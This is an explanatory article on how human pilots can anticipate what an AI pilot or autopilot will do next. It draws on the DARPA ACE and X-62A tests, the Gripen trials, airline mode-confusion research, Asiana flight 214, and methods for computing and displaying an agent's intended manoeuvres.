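# Showing a human pilot what an AI pilot will do next: intent displays, attention limits and alerting in the cockpit

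## Why does a pilot need to know what the machine will do next?

An AI pilot is software, usually built with machine learning, that chooses and flies an aircraft's manoeuvres. Since December 2022, such software has flown real fighters with people on board who remained responsible for the aircraft. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, includes the problem of how those people can know what the aircraft is about to do. Airline crews have long faced this problem when supervising autopilots, but combat flying leaves much less time to deal with it.

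In a close turning fight, an AI pilot rolls the fighter, pulls it through hard turns and reverses direction as the opponent moves. The human on board is busy with battle management, directing other aircraft and assigning targets to them. She can disengage the AI pilot at any moment with a switch on the stick, which pilots call "paddling off", and then she flies the aircraft herself. To use that switch well, she has to judge whether the next manoeuvre is safe and sensible while most of her attention is on a map of the wider battle.

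### The division of labour in ACE

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to build this arrangement in 2019 with its Air Combat Evolution programme, or ACE. The programme's page, DARPA's *ACE*, describes a hierarchy in which the human may set the strategy of an engagement, choose and rank the targets, and pick the weapon, while the software handles the details of how the aircraft manoeuvres and fights. The launch announcement, DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), justifies the arrangement on the grounds that software reacts faster than people do and that a pilot who no longer has to fly can command a group of uncrewed aircraft. DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but chose them as the test because air forces already use them to build trust in new pilots and because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome.

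Dan Javorsek, then the programme's manager, said in the announcement that the scenarios would get harder only once pilots were confident in the software's "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". He did not say how a pilot in the cockpit would predict what the software would do. Two years later, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) listed "interfaces" as one of five challenges, along with performance, infrastructure, verification and safety. He also marked the human's place "on the loop" as debatable.

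The hierarchy is less clear in practice because the pilot holds the disengage switch, which belongs to the lower level. She must still notice when the flying goes wrong, even though the programme is designed for her to focus on the larger battle.

### Why a view of the present comes too late

Ordinary flight instruments show the aircraft's current attitude, speed, height, and g (the acceleration the crew feels, in multiples of gravity). A supervisor who has only those instruments can't notice a manoeuvre until it has begun. Suppose she checks on the flying every *G* seconds, and then needs *R* seconds to understand what she sees, decide, and move her hand. In the worst case, her correction comes *G* + *R* seconds after the manoeuvre starts. If a display shows the manoeuvre *T* seconds ahead, that delay shrinks to *G* + *R* − *T*, so she can be sure of acting before the manoeuvre starts only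 if *T* is at least *G* + *R*. For example, if she glances every four seconds and takes two seconds to respond (illustrative figures), the display has to show six seconds ahead. The software may not be able to predict its own flying that far ahead, because the opponent may do something unexpected.

Six seconds is also a long time in a dogfight. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16 came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour in nose-to-nose engagements. If that was their closing speed, it equals 1,760 feet per second, and on a collision course they would have been little more than a second from meeting. A supervisor who starts to think at that point is too late to help, so she must have anticipated the pass, or something else must keep the aircraft apart.

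Accurate information about what the aircraft is doing now can also mislead a pilot. Aspen Pflughoeft, writing in Aerospace America in 2026, describes a flight in which First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, sat in the front seat of an F-16 while an AI agent evaded simulated missiles. At one point the agent turned left by banking right and pushing, where a human pilot would normally bank left and pull. This outside turn lifted the crew out of their seats under negative g and ended in a dive. Anyone watching the bank angle would have expected a right turn.

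### Situation awareness, workload and trust

Researchers would say such a turn tests the crew's situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of the field uses, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. From their seats, the crew in Wang's flight could perceive the right bank and understand that the agent was evading a missile. But to project the left turn with negative g, they needed to know that the agent was about to push.

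Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity the current tasks take up. A pilot who is assigning four targets by radio while a hard turn presses her into the seat has little capacity left for checking the next manoeuvre. A display that helps her predict what the machine will do next uses the same capacity, so a detailed one can hinder her more than it helps.

Calibrated trust means reliance that matches what the system can do. A pilot relies on the agent too much if she keeps her eyes on the battle map while the agent flies the aircraft towards the ground, and too little if she disengages it in the middle of a strange turn that would have evaded the missile. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the same project as Wang, told Aerospace America that the agents sometimes did things that a fighter pilot would not recognise as a traditional way to evade. To the pilot, an unfamiliar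 manoeuvre that works and a mistake can look the same for the first second or two.

Transparency is the extent to which a system shows its state, its reasons and its expected next actions. For example, a light marked "AI engaged" shows the state, a missile symbol behind the left wing shows the reason for a break turn, and a line curving down and to the left ahead of the aircraft shows the next action.

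That curving line would be a forward look, a display of what the AI pilot intends to do over the next few seconds. It might appear on the visor of her helmet or on a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's forward view. The number of seconds it covers is its look-ahead time, the *T* in the sum above. "Forward look" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term; researchers use the similar terms "intent display" and "predictive display". Saying that the AI pilot "intends" a manoeuvre is shorthand for saying that the software has computed it and will fly it unless the situation changes.

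### What AI pilots have flown, and who was on board

In August 2020, software beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat at the end of a DARPA contest. Testing later moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) reports 12 flight tests with AI agents at the controls between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the adversaries and weapons on ACE's flights that month were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. The agents behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, as the programme had expected.

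In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Defense One (2024) counts 21 test flights in the whole ACE series, from December 2022 to that month. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that an agent again flew the X-62A while the human aboard was there for safety. Officials would not say who won. The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently of the software, and Kohler adds that they never had to during the dogfights. That is good evidence that the agents stayed inside their safety limits, but not that the safety pilots knew what the agents would do next. Neither Kohler nor Breaking Defense describes what the safety pilots' displays showed.

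Wang's outside turn came from Have Remy, a later project on the same aircraft, in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works built agents to evade missiles. The students first sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the best agents fly the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. About half a dozen live flights followed in autumn 2025. According to Aerospace America, a crew of two took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety parameter, and then the crew took back the controls. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), the head of Skunk Works says of one such evasion that "the pilot didn't have to do anything".

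*Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the account by the developer, Lockheed Martin, reports more than 100 test points. It says that the students gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms, which assess how well an agent reproduces in the air what it did in simulation. Such a monitor could warn a crew that an agent is behaving differently than it did in simulation, but it is unclear whether it could also show them the agent's next turn. Lockheed Martin claims that the project proved the agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time", but does not describe what the crew saw.

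In April 2026, in a programme named HAVE HEAT, AI agents flew the X-62A on 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared pod (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A human safety pilot rides on all these test flights, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. Lockheed Martin says in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that delegating complex tasks to AI gives pilots "bandwidth" for tactical information. The release mentions no other task for the crew during the intercepts and no measurement of what they could have taken on.

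Sweden has tested an AI pilot in an ordinary production fighter, the Saab Gripen E. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the aircraft made three flights with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing for combat beyond visual range, where opponents are too far apart to see each other. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab (2025) says the aircraft gave control to Centaur, which flew the manoeuvres and "cued the pilot to fire". Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, adds that a safety pilot was present to take over if necessary. The Gripen E has one seat, so the pilot who received the cue also had to catch any mistake.

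That firing cue is the only part of the pilot's interface that Saab has made public. It signals when to act, and a pilot could follow it without knowing where the aircraft will turn next. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, said in TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) that the pilot remains the commander and gains "a lot of free brain power" for other things. Nilsson's slides for the company, *AI on wings*, list the agent's inputs (sensor data, a fused picture of the situation, the mission plan, commands) and outputs (manoeuvres, target engagement, communications), but include no display for the pilot among them. The slides also put the result against the human opponent at "50/50" in May, and a commander whose agent wins about half its fights has good reason to want to see its plans.

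Most recently, Saab announced in November 2026 that its own agents had also flown a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they can support a pilot in the cockpit or fly a separate uncrewed aircraft, but doesn't describe the pilot's task in the trials or mention a display. UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects* describes a Saab slide about plans for language models to support communication between agents and their operators. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use within months, so there may be little time to work out what pilots need to know about the agents' next actions.

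### Safety pilot, battle manager, airline crew

Most of the people in this flight record were safety pilots. A safety pilot is responsible for the aircraft itself, so she mainly needs to know whether it will exceed a limit in the next few seconds by flying too low, getting too close or pulling too much g. The agent's tactical reasons hardly matter to her, because she will take over at the limit whatever they are. A safety analysis for a flight test of neural-network control, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), calls the safety pilot "the last line of safety", ready to take control at any time. It also says the team will plan every scenario beforehand, script some, and try each one in simulation first.

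A test crew often has a rough idea of what the AI pilot will do next. The Have Remy crews had picked the scenario and the agent themselves, and had watched such agents fly in the simulator. A pilot in combat will have no test card, so the safety pilots' calm is weak evidence that she could do without a display.

The battle manager, ACE's intended user, only glances at what the aircraft is doing, so she needs to see quickly what it will do next. She also needs to know more than whether the manoeuvre is safe. The next turn might point her radar away from the target she is about to assign, or pull so much g that she cannot work the screen. If a manoeuvre is unusual, she needs to know the reason for it as well, so that she can decide whether to intervene. Apart from ACE's trust experiments, which gave pilots battle-management tasks, none of these trials has produced published evidence on a person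 in this position. In a single-seat Gripen she would also be the safety pilot, and one display would have to serve both jobs.

An airline crew monitors an autopilot that follows fixed rules, using modes and targets the crew choose. The aircraft may fly for an hour without surprising them, and when it does surprise them, the two pilots usually have more time to discuss it than a dogfight would allow. The problem they face is mode confusion, a pilot's false belief about which automatic mode is active or what it will do. The display therefore has to show clearly which rule the autopilot is following and what will make it switch to another.

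## What went wrong when autopilots did not say what they would do next?

An airliner's autopilot follows fixed rules, called modes, and a screen in front of each pilot shows the name of the mode in force. Even so, crews have been misreading the automation since the 1980s. In a 1995 report for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, *Feasibility Study into an Intelligent Flight Path Monitor*, Robson, Fairbanks and Shorthose counted at least 14 serious accidents in ten years in which pilots had misread an electronic display or misunderstood the autopilot's mode.

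### The strip of codes

A mode is one rule for controlling one thing. In heading-select mode, for instance, the autopilot turns the aircraft to the heading a pilot has dialled in and keeps it there. A modern airliner usually runs three modes at once, one each for engine thrust, turning, and pitching the nose up and down. The flight mode annunciator shows all three in a row at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that shows the artificial horizon, speed and height. On a Boeing 777 in mid-descent, the row might read HOLD, LOC, FLCH SPD. Those codes mean the thrust levers will stay where they are, the aircraft will follow the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, and the nose will move up or down to keep the chosen speed.

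AeroSafety World (2008) describes these annunciations as green and white text. On Boeing's airliners, green marks an active mode and white marks an armed one, which will take over when some condition is met. Suppose a pilot arms the LOC mode while the aircraft is flying a heading. LOC appears in white, and the aircraft keeps to its heading. When the aircraft reaches the localizer beam, LOC turns green and the aircraft banks towards the runway without further input from the pilot. The white code shows which mode comes next, but not when it will take over or what manoeuvre will follow.

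Randall Mumaw, then a human-factors researcher at Boeing, told a London symposium that some autopilot modes change without any input from the pilot. His slides, *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), also describe a layout problem in which pilots choose modes on one panel but have to look elsewhere, at the annunciator, to see which mode they got.

A pilot who misses a change in one mode code may not realize that the aircraft won't start its descent on time. Suppose a Boeing 747-400 is cruising in VNAV PTH, a mode in which it follows a vertical path calculated by its flight computer and starts its descent automatically at the planned point. Before then, a controller assigns a different cruising altitude, the pilot enters it into the computer, and the pitch code changes to VNAV ALT. The aircraft still flies level, at a normal speed, on the right route, but it will not start down at the planned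 point unless the pilot takes an extra step. If she has missed the code change, the first sign she can notice is that the descent doesn't begin. At eight nautical miles a minute, on a path that should lose about 300 feet per mile, she is 2,400 feet too high after one minute.

### Three questions

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied the crews of the first computerised airliners in the 1980s, reported that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, and what it would do next. A pilot who knows the code VNAV ALT can tell what the automation is doing, but she has to work out why, and what it will do next, from her memory of the rules.

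Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied the same problem through the 1990s, called it an "automation surprise" when an aircraft does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. They traced these surprises to a combination of automation that acts without an immediate command, gaps in the pilot's knowledge of it, and displays that give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three causes are present in the descent that never starts.

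They call for different remedies, though. If the main problem is what pilots know, airlines should train them better, and if it is the feedback, manufacturers should change the display. Mumaw's slides attribute much of the problem to training, which covered how to work the automation but neglected why and when to use each mode. Pilots learned a limited set of procedures and had no framework for reasoning about what the system would do.

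### Where pilots looked

Sarter, Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens examined this question in an eye-tracking study published in 2007. Twenty 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the other pilot, so the pilot being tested had no ordinary colleague to catch a mistake. The flight included several problems, among them a change of runway, a detour ordered by air traffic control and the change of cruising altitude described above. Three times, the researchers also made the annunciator show a pitch or autothrottle mode that was wrong for that phase of flight, without changing the aircraft's behaviour.

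Sarter (2024) summarises the results in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On average, the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciator, or about a minute and a half of the hour. A glance at it lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. They preferred to watch the aircraft's speed, height and attitude. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, and often missed changes the automation made.

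Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the annunciator after each false code, for a total of at least 30 looks, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that the mode was wrong. This was partly excusable because everything else on the screen was correct. But a mode governs what the aircraft does next, so if the codes had been genuine, the flight could have gone quite differently.

Sarter's review cites a 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London. Over all the flights, the modes changed 418 times, or about 35 times an hour. The pilots looked at the annunciator within ten seconds of 47% of the changes and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked the remaining 40%. Whether the pilot or the automation had triggered the change made no significant difference.

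Those percentages measure gaze, which is an imperfect stand-in for awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can know about something she has not looked at directly, and can look at an indication without understanding it. How much pilots look also varies between experiments. In a NASA simulator, ten airline crews checked the annunciator much more often. The pilot flying checked it every 9.5 seconds on average, and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. Memory tests are a useful cross-check. When Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots in mid-flight in 2001, the pilots remembered height, speed and position well. They knew that some mode was engaged but tended to forget which.

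More frequent glances would therefore solve only part of the problem. The pilots who looked at a false code and accepted it needed either better knowledge of the modes or a display that showed the consequence of the code. Nobody in these experiments had a second job as demanding as battle management, so a busy fighter pilot would probably follow such a strip less closely than these pilots did.

### Asiana flight 214

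On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Lacagnina (2014) retells the accident in *Mismanaged Descent*, using the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated it. A trainee captain with 33.5 hours of airline flying in the 777 was at the controls. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from behind. The trainee had to manage the descent without the radio beam that normally guides it, which was out of service.

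Air traffic control asked the crew to hold 180 knots until they were five miles out, and the aircraft drifted above the normal path. The displays showed the crew their height and distance, but the crew had to work out for themselves whether they were too high. An aircraft six miles out should be at about 1,800 feet, by the rule of thumb of 300 feet a mile, and theirs was passing 2,600 feet. The trainee also set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft would climb if they abandoned the landing.

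The pilot was still too high, so he selected FLCH SPD (flight level change speed), believing it would bring the aircraft down faster. In that mode, the automation flies to the selected altitude, which was now above the aircraft, so the thrust levers moved forward and the nose came up. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) puts that change at about 1,600 feet.

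The crew had seen the same code earlier in the approach, when it was harmless:

| Height | What the pilot flying had selected or done | Autothrottle code | What controlled the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,300 ft | FLCH SPD, autopilot on | HOLD | The autopilot, by raising or lowering the nose |
| 4,300 ft | Vertical speed mode, autopilot on | SPD | The autothrottle |
| Below 2,250 ft | FLCH SPD with 3,000 ft selected, autopilot on | THR | The autopilot, by raising the nose |
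| About 1,600 ft | Autopilot off, levers pulled to idle | HOLD | Only the pilot |

At 6,300 feet the autopilot was controlling the speed, so it did not matter that the autothrottle had stopped moving the levers. At 1,600 feet no automatic system was controlling the speed, but the annunciator still showed HOLD. To tell the difference, a pilot had to check the state of the autopilot as well and remember how the autopilot and autothrottle interact.

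Neither the pilots nor the observer noticed the change. The trainee told investigators he believed the autothrottle was "always working" and expected it to add power when the speed reached the target. FlightGlobal reports that an FAA test pilot on the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he had not understood the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that the feature was widely known.

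The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning the monitoring pilot's flight director back on. With the autopilot and both flight directors off, a 777's autothrottle returns to speed mode. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, the two flight director switches on flight 214 were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots.

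At 500 feet, where Asiana's procedures required a stable approach, the speed was exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly high. But the engines were at 24% of their rated fan speed instead of about 56%, and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. A pilot who checked only speed and path would have been satisfied, but the thrust levers were at idle and nothing was set to move them, so the speed would keep falling. At 219 feet, the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was well below the path. The instructor said "It's low", and the trainee raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor pushed the levers forward at about 100 feet, too late for the engines to produce enough thrust. At 39 feet, the speed was 103 knots and the stall warning was active. Three of the 291 passengers died.

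The display was only one cause among several. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. It lists fatigue, training and the complexity of the automation among the contributing factors. The airspeed was in view throughout, and the speed scale on a 777 has an arrow that marks the speed expected in ten seconds. The crew therefore already had a prediction of their airspeed, but it did not prevent the crash. A prediction doesn't help a pilot who isn't looking at it, and the trainee had little reason to look if he believed the autothrottle was maintaining the speed.

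### Attempts at repair

NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) argues that both a simpler design and better training on the system could reduce errors like the trainee's, and it proposes a low-energy alert for approaches. Designers can also make mode changes harder to miss, for instance with a cue that the pilot feels on her skin. Such a cue would help a pilot notice HOLD, but a pilot who shared the trainee's belief would still expect the engines to respond.

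Some researchers have tried to make the automation provide more information. Robson and colleagues proposed a monitor that would act as an artificial third pilot, assessing the flight independently and checking, among other things, whether the current autopilot setting suited the situation. They estimated that it would cost around £50 million to develop and saw certification as the main risk, since no regulator had then approved an AI system for a safety-critical use.

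Peter Johnson and Rachid Hourizi, at the University of Bath, thought the problem was how autopilots communicated. Their sponsor's announcement, *New system will improve interaction between autopilots and pilots* (2006), explains that existing autopilots gave only the immediate action, such as flying at 10,000 feet, and left the pilot to work out the next action and its purpose. Firefighters and soldiers tell each other the current situation, the action they are about to take, and the objective. Johnson and Hourizi built a prototype interface on that pattern, which comes close to answering Wiener's three questions. The announcement claims that the interface reduces the chance of mistakes and frees time for monitoring, but gives no test figures. It also suggests that working autopilots could have such an interface within a decade.

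Other designers replaced codes with pictures. In *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, an MIT thesis, Vakil (1996) drew the vertical path, where the modes are most confusing. Boeing's 787 now has a display of this type, which shows the flight path from the side.

In 2021 Mumaw, by then working at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed an "interpreter" display. It would sit beside the existing instruments and show, in simple graphics, what the autoflight system is actually doing and what it will do next. A mode code only stands for a rule, which the pilot has to combine with the targets, the other modes and the state of the aircraft to work out what will happen. An interpreter display would do this for her. On flight 214, such a display could have shown that the levers would remain at idle and that the speed would therefore drop below 137 knots.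 It addresses the first and third of Wiener's questions, but not "why".

Mumaw chose an add-on because better interfaces had existed for years without reaching airliners. He writes that several redesigns had reduced confusion and errors, but the newest jets still had much the same interfaces as before. He attributes this to economics. Airlines want pilots qualified on one model to be able to fly similar ones under the same type rating, the licence for a particular kind of aircraft, and a new interface could put that at risk. A new interface also adds to training costs, and manufacturers can't be sure that regulators will approve it. In his Boeing slides two decades earlier, he had already recommended better training in the short term because new interfaces would take longer to arrive.

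His paper reports only initial evaluation work, so the case for the interpreter display rests more on the design's logic than on proof that crews make fewer mistakes with it. NASA's Langley Research Center had tried a related display shortly before. *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study of that display, called "Automation Does What?". The researchers, who included Mumaw, compared it with a cockpit modelled on the 787, using pilots' comments, questionnaires, flight data and eye tracking.

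*Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* reports on another Langley experiment, in which ten airline crews flew with a display that predicted the aircraft's path for the next five minutes. Ordinary path displays project present conditions forward, so they are wrong when the aircraft is slowing down or about to change mode. The Langley system computed the path from what the automation was doing and what it was set to do next, including upcoming mode changes. For the 747 in VNAV ALT, such a display would show a level line running past the point where the crew expected to descend, and they could see it minutes before the mistake took effect.

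### From named modes to a learned agent

A learned AI pilot may have no modes to display. A neural network trained by trial and error typically takes in numbers that describe its own aircraft and the opponent's, and puts out commands many times a second. Nobody has written a rule called "break turn", and nothing inside the network needs to correspond to one. Engineers could add a second program that labels what the agent appears to be doing. If the label were wrong, the pilot might not notice, just as the 747 crews almost never noticed their false codes. She would also have no description of the agent's behavior to look up, as a 747 pilot has for VNAV ALT.

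An AI-flown aircraft still has modes outside the agent itself. An X-62A crew could be mistaken about which agent they had selected, or about whether they or the agent had the controls. Flight 214 went wrong at a handover, when the trainee took over part of the job by hand and the automation stopped doing another part. If the pilot of an AI-flown fighter nudges the throttle, she needs to know at once whether the software still controls the speed.

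Pilots would probably still prefer watching the aircraft to reading codes if an AI were flying, since that preference comes from the pilots rather than the autopilot. This is a reason to show what the AI will do next as a path or a speed, in the part of the display where pilots already look.

The airliner timing is too slow for air combat. In the 737 experiment, pilots who checked a mode change within ten seconds were among the prompt ones, but an F-16 in a hard turn can roughly reverse its direction in that time. The five-minute prediction is also out of reach. An airliner's computer can make it because it has the modes, targets and flight plan that determine the next action, but no computer on board a fighter has the opponent's plan.

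## How can an intended manoeuvre be computed and shown?

Some AI pilots store a planned path, as an airliner's flight computer does, and a display can draw it. A planning agent tests sequences of actions in an internal model before it acts, and engineers can send the sequence it chooses directly to a display. Many learned agents have no such path, because they choose only one set of stick and throttle commands at a time. To predict where such an agent will be in four seconds, engineers have to run it in a simulation and assume how its opponent will behave.

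### Reading a plan or running a policy

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) directly compares these two methods in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The researchers trained several agents to play the game, then tried to predict each agent's next five moves, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One agent, MuZero, plans by searching through a learned model of the game. A predictor given only the current position and move got MuZero's next five moves right 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan to the predictor's input raised this to 87%.

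Even a perfect reading of the plan would produce some wrong predictions, because MuZero searches again at every move and can choose a different action from the one it planned earlier. A display that draws a planner's stored path would have the same problem.

For agents without an explicit plan, the researchers ran the agent's policy (here, a neural network that turns a situation into an action) in a learned simulation of the game. This worked even better than reading plans, because the simulation was almost a perfect copy. They then degraded the simulations by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or showing the character slightly away from its true position. Accuracy generally fell further for the simulated policies than for the stored plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that a bad simulation puts the agent in situations it never met in training, so it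 behaves as it never would in the real game.

They also painted one empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it. The square had no effect on the score. For the agents without explicit plans, reading the network's internal activity did not help, probably because nothing in training led the network to represent the square. A pilot will often care about things the agent's training never scored, such as whether the next turn points her radar away from a target. Engineers may find no trace of such things inside the network, but they can check a simulated path for any of them.

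Sokoban has no opponent, though. For an agent in a dogfight, the loop would look roughly like this:

1. Copy the present situation into a simulation, including the fighter's position, speed and attitude, the sensors' best estimate of the opponent's, and anything the agent keeps in memory.
2. Feed that situation to a copy of the agent's policy and take the command it returns.
3. Choose a command for the simulated opponent by some assumed rule, for instance that it holds its present turn.
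4. Move both aircraft forward by a small step, say a tenth of a second, using the equations of flight.
5. Save the fighter's new position, bank angle and g, and go back to step 2 until the simulation reaches the look-ahead time.
6. Draw the saved points, then discard them and start again from step 1 with fresh sensor data.

Each pass computes *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, π(*s*ₖ), ω(*s*ₖ)), where *s*ₖ is the situation at step *k*, π is the agent's policy, ω is the assumed opponent and *f* is the flight model. A four-second forecast in steps of a tenth of a second takes 40 passes, and redrawing it ten times a second takes 400 passes a second. If the agent picks partly at random among good actions, the copy and the original can also diverge by chance. Chung and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable action.

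Running a model faster than real time long predates learned agents. Kreifeldt and Wempe (1973), in *Pilot Performance During a Simulated Standard Instrument Procedure Turn*, used this method to draw a light aircraft's predicted path over the next 30 seconds. The prediction required an assumption about the pilot's control input, and they chose the simplest, that the pilot would centre the stick. The aircraft then keeps its present rate of turn, so its heading after *T* seconds is ψ = *a*₀ + *a*₁*T*, where *a*₀ is roughly the present heading and *a*₁ roughly the present turn rate. Adding up the velocity over time gives the position. The velocity is *U* cos ψ + *W*ₓ in one direction and *U* sin ψ + *W*ᵧ in the other, where *U* is airspeed and *W* is wind.

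The computer calculated points two seconds apart, joined them with straight lines and redrew the line 20 times a second. Pilots did not actually keep the stick centred, as the prediction assumed, but each redraw started from the aircraft's true state, so the resulting error had little time to grow. The far end of the line was less steady, and Kreifeldt and Wempe warned that this "tail" could make disturbing movements.

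Their line shows where the aircraft will go if nobody gives a new command. A display of the intended manoeuvre also has to include commands the agent has not given yet. On Wang's flight, a path computed from the right bank alone would have shown a right turn until the agent pushed and the aircraft went left.

### When the opponent does something else

The assumed opponent in step 3 is the weakest part of the loop. Suppose the simulated opponent breaks left. The simulated agent follows it, so the display shows the pilot a left turn. If the real opponent breaks right, the real agent goes right too, and the display will have been wrong however accurate the flight model is.

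*AeroCast* (2026) presents a system of the same name that predicts the paths of non-cooperative aerial obstacles, and compares it with four other methods. All five had low errors when predicting less than a second ahead. The paper attributes this to physics, since an aircraft's present motion tightly limits where it can be in a second. Every method's errors grew as it predicted further ahead, and the gap between good and poor methods widened beyond two seconds.

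Watching an aircraft for longer does not necessarily improve predictions of where it is going. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) found this at airports without a control tower, where pilots announce their intentions by radio. Adding the radio calls improved the predictions, especially those further ahead, and even fairly old calls were useful. *V2TATC* (2026) makes the same point about controlled airspace, where an instruction to turn or climb can change an aircraft's path within seconds and a forecast from tracking data cannot anticipate the change. A fighter's computer can get equivalent information about its own agent by running the agent's policy, but it has no such information about an enemy pilot.

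Engineers can improve on the assumption that an opponent will hold its present turn. *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026) describes a pursuit system that treats the chase as a game, predicts the target's path by assuming it makes the best decisions for its own ends, and keeps updating the prediction. The position error rose from 1.36 to 42.53 millimetres over the range of forecast lengths tested. Errors this small don't apply directly to jets, but the thirtyfold increase is a reason for caution about long forecasts. The designers used these measurements to choose a forecast length that balanced accuracy against computing time. The prediction can also be wrong if a clever opponent avoids the best move because it is expected.

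Small errors also compound in the loop, because each step starts from the result of the one before. The model in *V2TATC* predicts four future steps at once, which keeps its error about level across them in exchange for a slightly less accurate first step. Engineers could train a similar network on records of an AI pilot's fights to predict its whole path at once. This would be faster than the loop, but the network would be a second learned system imitating the agent, so it could be wrong about the agent as well as the opponent.

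### Four seconds of a hard turn

A science adviser to ACE told The New Yorker in January 2022 that four seconds of preview is "a very long time", and calculations for a hard turn support this.

In a level turn at *n* g, the wings produce a force of *n* times the aircraft's weight. One part of it holds the aircraft up, and the remaining √(*n*² − 1) pulls it sideways into the turn. Dividing the sideways acceleration by the speed *V* gives the rate of turn:

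ω = *g*√(*n*² − 1) / *V*

At 231 metres per second (about 450 knots) and 5 g, the turn rate is 9.81 × 4.90 / 231, or 0.208 radians (about 12 degrees) per second. In four seconds the aircraft turns through about 48 degrees on a circle with a radius of about 1.1 kilometres. This puts it about 360 metres to one side of where it would have been flying straight, so it is useful for the pilot to know about the turn before it starts.

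The same four seconds give the opponent time to spoil the forecast. If its real acceleration differs from the assumed one by *a*, its predicted position will be wrong by about ½*at*². For a difference of 5 g:

| Look-ahead time | Error in the opponent's position |
| --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | About 100 m |
| 4 seconds | About 390 m |
| 8 seconds | About 1.6 km |

The formula assumes that the extra acceleration has a constant direction, which becomes less accurate as the opponent turns. If the forecast showed the opponent flying straight but it flew the 5 g turn above, its forecast and actual positions would be about 1.4 kilometres apart after eight seconds.

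How much this matters for the fighter's own path depends on the range. An error of 390 metres across the line of sight shifts the direction to the opponent by about 15 degrees at 1.5 kilometres and by about 38 degrees at 500 metres. An agent that is simply pointing its nose at the opponent would need a moderately different turn at the longer range and a very different one at the shorter range. So a four-second forecast may be sound when the aircraft are far apart and badly wrong in a close fight, and a display with one fixed look-ahead time would not show this difference.

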